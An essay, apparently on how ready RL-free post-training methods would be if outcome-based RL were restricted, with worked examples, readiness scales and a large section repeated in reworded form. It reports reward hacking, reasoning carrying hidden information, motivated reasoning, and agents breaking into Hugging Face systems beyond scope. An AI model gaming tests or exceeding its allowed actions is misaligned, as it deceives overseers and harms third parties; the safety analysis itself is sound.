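# How long fallback training methods for language models stay usable when they are not run at frontier scale

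## Training without outcome-based reinforcement learning, and why it might be needed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers build these models in stages, and for the strongest current models, one of the later stages is reinforcement learning (RL) on task outcomes. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the final result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Some researchers think much of the danger from these models comes from this stage. A law, an international agreement or a company's own decision might one day stop or limit it, and developers would then have to fall back on methods that don't use it.

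Several methods for training without outcome-based reinforcement learning are in daily use. It is less clear whether a developer that had never run them on its largest models could switch to them on the day a restriction took effect and produce a good model. Nobody seems to have studied this directly, so any answer has to be inferred from evidence on parts of the question.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

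In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If given a question, it may answer or may write more questions in the same style.

Everything after that is post-training, and it normally opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts together with good responses and trains the model to predict the tokens of those responses. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns, the loss is

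$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

It falls as the model gives more probability to the demonstrated response. This is the pretraining objective again, on text that somebody chose.

RL usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but current practice is less orderly than that sequence suggests. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that mix fixed demonstrations, preference data, RL on fresh attempts and a late round of transfer from teacher models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives a simpler example, although its model is very small by present standards at 7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned a base model on 776,000 worked examples and then ran RL on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition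 problems, rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% after RL.

In one update, for example, the model writes eight attempts at the question "What is the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5?", whose answer is 1. Two attempts end in 1 and get a reward of 1 from the checker, and the other six get 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training step then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to those weights. GRPO also caps how far one step can move the model and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference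 copy.

If the whole model were a single adjustable number $s$ that set its chance of a right answer, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, one step of size 0.5 with the weights above would raise $p$ from 25% to about 29%. The model then writes eight new attempts, and the cycle repeats over many questions.

The weight applies to the entire attempt. Suppose one of the two right attempts reasoned that every power of 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. That is false ($7$ itself leaves 2), but the final answer matches, so the update reinforces the false step too. Similarly, if the task is to make a program pass its tests and the model passes them without fixing the program, the update reinforces the workaround. Most of the safety concern about outcome-based RL stems from this property.

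### The methods that do without it

An RL-free method contains no loop in which the model acts, receives a reward and changes in response to it. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on curated examples, with no later stage. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites work in which SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave alignment comparable to that of much larger models. The known weakness of SFT is that demonstrations show only good paths, so a small mistake can put the model in a situation no example covered, and errors compound.

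In rejection sampling, the developer samples many responses from the model itself, keeps those that pass a check and fine-tunes on them with the ordinary SFT loss. The check may be a trained reward model or, for mathematics, a comparison with the known answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field, and says developers apply it after SFT, after RL, or both.

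Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. Its predecessor, RL from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons between responses and then runs RL against that reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the penalised problem has a known best solution for any reward $r$:

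$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for $r$ and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Now assume that the chance of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is a logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt-only term appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

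$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the better response by 2 and lowering that of the worse one by 3 reduces the loss on that pair to 0.47. The developer needs a file of pairs and a training run like one for a classifier, during which the model never has to generate anything.

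In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or full token probabilities of another model, the teacher. Zhao and colleagues prefer to see this as a way to preserve behaviour and move it between stages and between models, though it is often thought of as compression. If the teacher was trained with RL, only the distillation step itself is RL-free.

The remaining family of methods relies on pretraining text. A developer can write or select that text so that the base model already leans towards good conduct, or can steer post-training towards the well-behaved characters the text contains. These methods affect how a model behaves much more than how well it solves problems, so they complement the other methods but could hardly replace them.

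### Where the border runs

Rejection sampling looks like SFT from one side and like RL from the other, and the algebra is short enough to show why. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples $M$ attempts $y_1,\dots,y_M$ from the current model and moves the parameters in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Let the reward $r_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and say that $k$ attempts are right. The wrong ones drop out of the sum:

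$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{right } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = \frac{k}{M}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{right } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big).$$

The bracket is exactly the SFT step on the $k$ accepted samples. The two updates point the same way and differ only by the factor $k/M$, the share of attempts that passed. (If the developer averages the SFT loss over all $M$ attempts and gives the rejected ones weight zero, even that factor disappears.)

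Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, generalise this. They show that with 0/1 rewards REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO all climb an increasing function of one quantity, the probability $p$ of a right answer. For REINFORCE the function is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The one-number model from the worked example, with two right attempts in eight, makes the difference visible:

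| Method | Weight on a right attempt | Weight on a wrong attempt | Push on $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Rejection sampling | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

On a single question, the choice of function changes only the step size. Across many questions, it also changes how much weight the hard ones get, since $\log p$ is steepest where $p$ is small. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions over plain $p$, and they compare the debate over the algorithms to the old one over logistic regression and support vector machines.

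The methods also produce similar results, at least on small models. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple rejection-sampling method was competitive with GRPO and with PPO, the older standard algorithm. In the paper's tests, GRPO's main advantage came from discarding questions on which every attempt failed.

The one real difference is when the samples are drawn. The equality above holds while the samples come from the current model. In the offline version, the developer samples once from the starting model, filters the results, and fine-tunes on that fixed set. After the first few steps, the model has changed and the samples no longer represent what it would produce. *DeepSeekMath* compared this with drawing fresh samples during training, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two versions performed about equally early in training,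 but the one with fresh samples did clearly better later. Zhao and colleagues classify the whole field by a similar criterion, whether a model learns from its own current samples or from text supplied from elsewhere. They put replayed samples from earlier versions of the model in the second group.

SFT can also be written as a form of RL. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient whose reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, that SFT on successful examples maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are all-or-nothing. If mathematical form decided what counts as RL, nearly all post-training would qualify. The labels used in the literature are not a reliable guide either. *Rethinking RL for LLM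 Reasoning* (2026) applies the term "RL-free" to a method that fine-tunes contrastively on the base model's own attempts, at the few points in an answer where the model is most uncertain. It reports that the method matches full RL on mathematics benchmarks.

The wording of a restriction would determine how many fallback methods remain. A rule that named algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, would still allow rejection sampling with fresh samples, which is effectively policy-gradient training. A rule against repeated cycles of sampling and updating would limit rejection sampling to a single pass. A rule against selecting any training data by task outcome would exclude rejection sampling entirely, along with DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers. This strictest wording probably best fits the reason for a restriction, because a filter that checks only the final answer accepts the attempt with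 the false step about powers of 7, and an attempt that games the tests, as readily as RL rewards them.

### Would less RL make models safer?

Fallback methods that avoid outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) are useful mainly if outcome-based RL makes models more dangerous, and people who worry about the same risks disagree about whether it does. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong post written when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was new, argues that it does. According to the post, a model that only imitates human text is under weak pressure to exceed human ability, has no training incentive to plan ahead or deceive strategically, and does any step-by-step reasoning in language people can read. Open-ended RL, the post argues, rewards planning directly and removes human performance as a natural ceiling. It also rewards any chain of reasoning that leads to the right result, including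 one that carries hidden information. The post exempts RLHF because it considers RLHF a way to make a model more helpful without making it much more capable.

One commenter accepts that adding RL to a given model makes it riskier, but compares two ways of reaching the same level of capability. One uses a modest text generator plus RL-trained reasoning, and the other uses a much stronger text generator without RL. The first system does more of its thinking in written steps that an overseer can inspect, while the second does more of it inside the network. Since much of the concern about AI grows with how clever the underlying model is, a route that needs a cleverer base model for the same usefulness may be the worse choice. Other participants doubted the premise about written steps, because the visible reasoning could reflect only a small part of what the network computes, and a model can write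 a bad justification for a bad action and then take it. The post's author objected to the framing, arguing that safety policy should first keep capability below a dangerous level and only then ask which method gets there most safely.

Which comparison is relevant depends on what a restriction covers. If a rule limited only outcome-based RL, developers would have a strong incentive to make up the lost performance with larger base models, so the commenter's comparison would be the relevant one. If the rule also capped overall capability, the author's would be. I don't think the debate can settle whether less RL is safer in general, because the two sides hold different things fixed.

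## Training without outcome-based reinforcement learning, and why it might be needed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers train these models in stages, and for the strongest current models, one of the later stages is reinforcement learning (RL) on task outcomes. In this stage, the model attempts a problem, a checker grades the final result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Some researchers think much of the danger in advanced AI comes from this stage. A law, an international agreement or a company's own decision might one day stop or limit it, and developers would then have to fall back on methods that don't use it.

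Developers already use several training methods that don't rely on outcome-based reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether a developer that had never used them alone on its largest models could produce a good model with them as soon as a restriction took effect. Nobody seems to have studied that question directly, so any answer has to be inferred from evidence about parts of it.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

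The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it better predicts each next token. This produces a base model, which continues documents. If a user gives it a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style.

Everything after that is post-training, and it normally opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts together with good responses and trains the model to predict the tokens of those responses. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns, the loss is

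$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

It falls as the model gives more probability to the demonstrated response. This is the pretraining objective again, on text that somebody chose.

RL usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but in current practice the stages are less cleanly separated. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that mix fixed demonstrations, preference data, RL on fresh attempts and a late round of transfer from teacher models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) is still a useful example of the simple sequence, although its model is tiny by present standards at 7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned a base model on 776,000 worked examples and then ran RL on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. Accuracy on MATH, a set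 of competition problems, rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% after RL.

In one update, the model might make eight attempts at the question "What is the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5?", whose answer is 1. If two attempts end in 1, the checker gives each of those a reward of 1 and each of the other six a reward of 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training step then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to those weights. GRPO also limits how far one step can move the model and adds a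 penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

In a simplified case, the whole model is a single adjustable number $s$, and its chance of a right answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $p$ starts at 25%, one step of size 0.5 with the weights above raises it to about 29%. The model then writes eight new attempts, and the cycle repeats over many questions.

The weight applies to the entire attempt. Suppose one of the two correct attempts includes the claim that every power of 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. That is false (7 itself leaves 2), but the final answer matches, so the update reinforces the false step too. Likewise, if the task is to make a program pass its tests and the model finds a way to pass them without fixing the program, the update reinforces that workaround. Much of the safety worry about outcome-based RL starts from this property.

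### The methods that do without it

An RL-free method never updates the model based on rewards for its actions. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on curated examples, with no later stage. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave alignment comparable to that of much larger models. The known weakness of SFT is that demonstrations show only good paths, so a small mistake puts the model in a situation no example covered, and errors compound.

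In rejection sampling, the developer samples many responses from the model itself, keeps those that pass a check, and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary SFT loss. The check may be a trained reward model or, for mathematics, a comparison with the known answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. Developers apply it after SFT, after RL, or at both points.

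Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. Its predecessor, RL from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons between responses and then runs RL against that reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the penalised problem has a known best solution for any reward $r$:

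$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for $r$ and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Now assume that the chance of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is a logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt-only term appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

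$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the better response by 2 and lowering the worse one's by 3 reduces the loss on that pair to 0.47. The developer needs a file of pairs and a classifier-style training run, and the model doesn't have to generate anything while it trains.

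In distillation, a student model trains on examples from a teacher model, learning to reproduce the teacher's outputs or full token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prefer to see this as a way to preserve behaviour and move it between stages and between models, though it is often thought of as compression. If the teacher was trained with RL, distillation avoids RL only in the student's own training.

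The remaining family of methods relies on pretraining. A developer can write or select pretraining text so that the base model already tends to behave well, or can steer the model towards the good conduct it learned in pretraining. These methods affect how a model behaves much more than how well it solves problems, so they complement the other methods but could hardly replace them.

### Where the border runs

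Rejection sampling looks like SFT from one side and like RL from the other, and the algebra is short enough to show why. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples $M$ attempts $y_1,\dots,y_M$ from the current model and moves the parameters in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Let the reward $r_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and say that $k$ attempts are right. The wrong ones drop out of the sum:

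$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{right } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = \frac{k}{M}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{right } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big).$$

The bracket is exactly the SFT step on the $k$ accepted samples. The two updates point the same way and differ only by the factor $k/M$, the share of attempts that passed. (If the developer averages the SFT loss over all $M$ attempts and gives the rejected ones weight zero, even that factor disappears.)

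Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, generalise this. They show that with 0/1 rewards REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO all climb an increasing function of one quantity, the probability $p$ of a right answer. For REINFORCE the function is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The one-number model from the worked example, with two right attempts in eight, makes the difference visible:

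| Method | Weight on a right attempt | Weight on a wrong attempt | Push on $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Rejection sampling | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

On a single question, this difference only changes the step size, but across many questions it changes how much weight the hard ones get, because $\log p$ is steepest where $p$ is small. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions over plain $p$, and they compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers.

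The methods also produce similar results, at least in published experiments on mathematical reasoning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple rejection-sampling method was competitive with GRPO and with PPO, the older standard algorithm. In these tests, GRPO's main advantage came from discarding questions on which every attempt failed.

The equality above, however, holds only while the attempts come from the current model. In the offline version, the developer samples once from the starting model, filters the samples, and fine-tunes on that fixed set. As training changes the model, the samples no longer reflect what it would produce. *DeepSeekMath* compared this version with one that used fresh samples, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two performed similarly early in training, but the version with fresh samples was clearly better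 later. Zhao and colleagues classify the whole field by a similar criterion, whether a model learns from its own current attempts or from text supplied from elsewhere. They count replayed attempts from earlier versions of the model as supplied from elsewhere.

SFT can also be described as a form of RL. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient whose reward is zero unless the model reproduces the demonstration exactly, and inversely proportional to the demonstration's probability if it does. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves, following Qin and Springenberg, that SFT maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are all-or-nothing. Classifying methods by their mathematical form would therefore make nearly all post-training count as RL. The labels papers give their own methods are no more reliable as a way to classify them. *Rethinking RL for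 LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "RL-free" for a method that fine-tunes on the base model's own attempts, at the points in an answer where the model is most uncertain, and reports that it matches full RL on mathematics benchmarks.

The wording of a restriction would determine how many fallback methods remain. A rule that named algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, would still allow rejection sampling with fresh samples, which is effectively policy-gradient training. A rule against repeated cycles of sampling and updating would allow only single-pass rejection sampling. A rule against selecting any training data by task outcome would exclude both rejection sampling on correct answers and DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers. This strictest wording probably also best fits the reason for having a restriction, because a filter that checks only the final answer accepts the attempt with the false step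 about powers of 7, and an attempt that games the tests, as readily as RL rewards them.

### Would less RL make models safer?

Fallback methods that avoid outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) are worth keeping mainly if such RL makes models less safe, and people who worry about the same risks disagree about whether it does. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong post written when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was new, argues that it does. According to the post, a model that only imitates human text is under weak pressure to exceed human ability and has no training incentive to plan ahead or deceive strategically. When it reasons step by step, it does so in language that people can read. The post argues that open-ended RL, by contrast, rewards planning directly, removes human performance as a natural reference point, and rewards any chain of reasoning that leads to the right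 result, including one that carries hidden information. The post exempts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), arguing that it makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable.

One commenter accepted that adding RL to a given model makes it riskier, but compared systems at the same level of capability. Developers can reach that level with a modest text generator plus RL-trained reasoning, or with a much stronger text generator and no RL. The first system does more of its thinking in written steps that an overseer can inspect, rather than inside the network. And if much of the concern about AI grows with how clever the base model is, a method that needs a cleverer one to be equally useful may be the worse choice. Another participant doubted that the written steps are so informative, because they could reflect only a small part of what the network computes, and a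 model can write a bad justification and then do the bad thing. The original poster objected to comparing systems at equal capability, arguing that developers should first keep capability below a dangerous level, and only then ask which method reaches the permitted level most safely.

The two sides hold different things fixed, so whether less RL is safer has no single answer. Which comparison is relevant depends on what a restriction covers. If a rule limited only outcome-based RL, developers would have a strong incentive to make up the lost performance with larger base models, and the commenter's comparison would apply. If the rule also capped overall capability, the author's comparison would apply.

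Another objection is that "RL" is too broad a category. On this view, the results of training are harder to predict when the training signal leaves the model more freedom in how it earns reward. Rewarding a model for reaching a distant goal leaves the means open, while scoring every step constrains them. RL in which people read and rate whole attempts is therefore more predictable than RL in which an automatic check looks only at the end result. An SFT run that copies an RL-trained model may also inherit whatever that model picked up. These points support aiming any restriction at outcome-based RL specifically and giving little weight to an "RL-free" label by itself.

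Stuhlmüller goes further in *Against RL*, an essay from Elicit, which builds AI for scientific reasoning. He argues that RL wastes data. When a new product feature fails, a good team works out why, learns a lot from that one case, and knows which conclusions not to draw, whereas RL makes only a small update. He also argues that RL pushes models away from readable reasoning, citing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an RL-trained model whose reasoning mixed languages, and that its blind search for reward leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what was intended. He proposes replacing RL with "System 2 learning", training that deliberately reflects on what the data justify believing. But he doesn't offer a worked-out method, and his complaint that each data point triggers a fixed, simple update applies equally to SFT and DPO. His argument therefore supports developing a new kind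 of training more than keeping existing methods in reserve.

### For and against keeping a reserve

Keeping a fallback method in reserve is insurance against restrictions on training. Developers will delay, lobby and request exemptions if a restriction leaves them with nothing to train. A rehearsed alternative makes the restriction easier to obey, so governments and companies can more credibly threaten or promise it. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about zero and thought legislation highly unlikely. That still seems right for a permanent ban. Temporary limits look more plausible than they did, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had slowed the training of some of its most advanced systems to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da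 IA* (2026).

One objection to keeping RL-free methods in reserve is that the research would advance capabilities. If a technique gets more out of a model without RL, somebody will add RL to it, and the combination will normally do better still. This objection carries weight against inventing stronger RL-free methods, but much less against maintaining published ones such as SFT and DPO, which would teach the field little that it could not already read. A stronger objection is that the people who could maintain the reserve could also be making RL safer, for instance by having reviewers judge how a model reached its answer, and that work would be useful whether or not RL was ever restricted.

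How much maintenance a reserve of fallback methods needs depends partly on what laboratories already do. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, divides the methods in practical use for alignment training (training meant to make a model try to do the right thing) into two classes. One class rewards good conduct during goal-oriented reinforcement learning. A judge, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or constitution, and the training rewards the actions that fit. Pachocki writes that this works well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were out of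 scope and contrary to the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

The other class relies on the model's ability to generalise from pretraining data, through specially written datasets or by focusing the model on an "aligned" part of that data. Pachocki sees a weakness in this approach. If a well-disposed model is later trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, where its thoughts still sound decent but justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model probably showed this.

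Pachocki says OpenAI invests heavily across the whole spectrum between the two. People at OpenAI are therefore practising some of the fallback methods on frontier models today, but in combination with heavy RL and on conduct rather than problem-solving skill. The weakness Pachocki describes might even shrink under a restriction on RL, since the optimisation pressure that distorts the model's thoughts would be weaker or gone. That is an inference, and his essay reports no frontier model trained without RL.

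## What it means for an unused training method to be ready

A training method is ready when a particular team can use it to turn a particular base model into a model of a stated quality. Let $Q_T(m,b)$ be the quality that team $T$ reaches with method $m$ on base model $b$ in the time it has. The method is ready for a target quality $q$ if $Q_T(m,b) \ge q$, so a change in the team, method, base model or target can change whether this condition holds. Developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rejection sampling and distillation every day, but that doesn't establish that these methods are ready for a different team, base model or target.

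A training method's effect can depend on the base model, even when everything else stays fixed. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that finishing pretraining on small amounts of high-quality mathematics and code improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 24.0%, and on MATH by 6.4%. The improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

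Readiness also depends on the team. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two groups of programmers who worked on the same compiler. Group A had written it, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text and extensive design notes, and could ask group A for advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed changes that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have wrecked the design. Group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Naur concluded that the programmers' most important knowledge was not in the documents.

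The quality target usually needs to include scores from more than one test. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that a fine-tuning method called SDFT raised an agent's score on multi-step search from 25.0 to 38.0. The same training cut the agent's score on a telecom customer-service test from 45.9 to 21.7 and on instruction following from 84.8 to 53.6. A developer who tested only search would think SDFT was ready.

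Two teams that use a method with the same name may be doing quite different things. Rejection sampling, for example, leaves open the choice of prompts, sampling temperature, number of attempts and reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

### Four steps of readiness

At the lowest step of readiness, someone has described a method but nobody has shown that it works. The forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* describes a proposal that its author and others had been making for a couple of years, that developers put many clearly marked examples of good conduct into pretraining data. A developer with only such a proposal knows what to try, but not how much data to use or how it will affect the model.

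The next step is a demonstration on a small model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. This is encouraging, but frontier developers apply far more post-training, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after that.

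A method reaches the step above when a developer has run it once at frontier scale. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2. For post-training it chose SFT, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO), because it considered more complex RL algorithms less stable and harder to scale. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes six rounds, with a reward model that only filtered responses and the best models seeding the next round. (A rule against repeated cycles of sampling and updating would still forbid this recipe.)

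Meta then dropped the Llama 3 recipe. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's disclosures, reports that Llama 4 was trained with light SFT, online RL and light DPO instead. In its announcement, quoted in the web notes *llama 4*, Meta gave as one reason that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model". Unless Meta has kept using it privately, the Llama 3 recipe is an example of a frontier method that its developers no longer use.

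At the top step, a developer has run the method on the current generation of base models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) comes close. Its developers replaced the mixed RL stage of their previous pipeline with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token. With $N$ teachers $\pi_{E_i}$ and weights $w_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

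where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's. DeepSeek used this on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. However, it had trained the more than ten teachers with RL, so the final stage is on the top step but the whole pipeline isn't RL-free. No developer seems to have published a current frontier model whose training avoided RL from end to end.

### Why NASA's scale doesn't quite fit

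NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a well-known engineering scale for judging readiness. They run from 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in operation. NASA describes a TRL as a performance history, a record of what engineers demonstrated and under what conditions. A system gets the level of its least mature part. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) applies this rule to models, data pipelines and software. The rule suits fallback training well because good training code is of little use without a permitted source of data.

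NASA's guidance also lowers a proven system to level 5, at least initially, if engineers put it into a new architecture and a new environment. The system may rise to level 6 or 7 if the differences turn out to be small. National Academies Press' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* gives the example of a new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle, which would not start at level 9. Readiness also depends on the team, since NASA's software definitions, reprinted by National Academies Press, require "sustaining engineering support" at the top level.

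NASA's rule treats a change of surroundings as an occasional event, but a post-training method's surroundings include the base model, which changes with every generation. An unused method would drop to level 5 at the first new base model and stay there, whether it had missed one generation or five. The scale also cannot show that the required quality has risen while the method has stayed the same.

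Adaptations for AI fix part of this. *RAIL* (2026) notes that the machine-learning version includes "switchbacks", which let a technology return to an earlier level. It also cites interviews in which defence experts called the classical scale an ineffective metric for AI. But somebody has to review a method before its level can fall, and people tend to forget to review methods they don't use. A claim such as "this recipe is proven at frontier scale" can also become false over time, so it is safer to record the base model and the date with every claim of readiness, as in "Meta ran this recipe on Llama 3 405B in 2024".

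### Decay and falling behind

A method can lose readiness by decaying or by falling behind. It decays when $Q_T(m,b)$ drops because people have left or forgotten details, or because the software no longer runs on current machines. It falls behind when $q$ rises, so that the team can still do everything it once did but the result no longer meets the standard.

If Meta repeated its Llama 3 work perfectly today, it would get a model that scores 51.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In Meta's own comparison from July 2024, that score was almost 10 points above the January 2024 version of GPT-4 (41.4%) and about 8 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59.4%), which was released in June 2024. The standard has risen since then, so a perfect repeat would now fall well short of it even if the method had not decayed.

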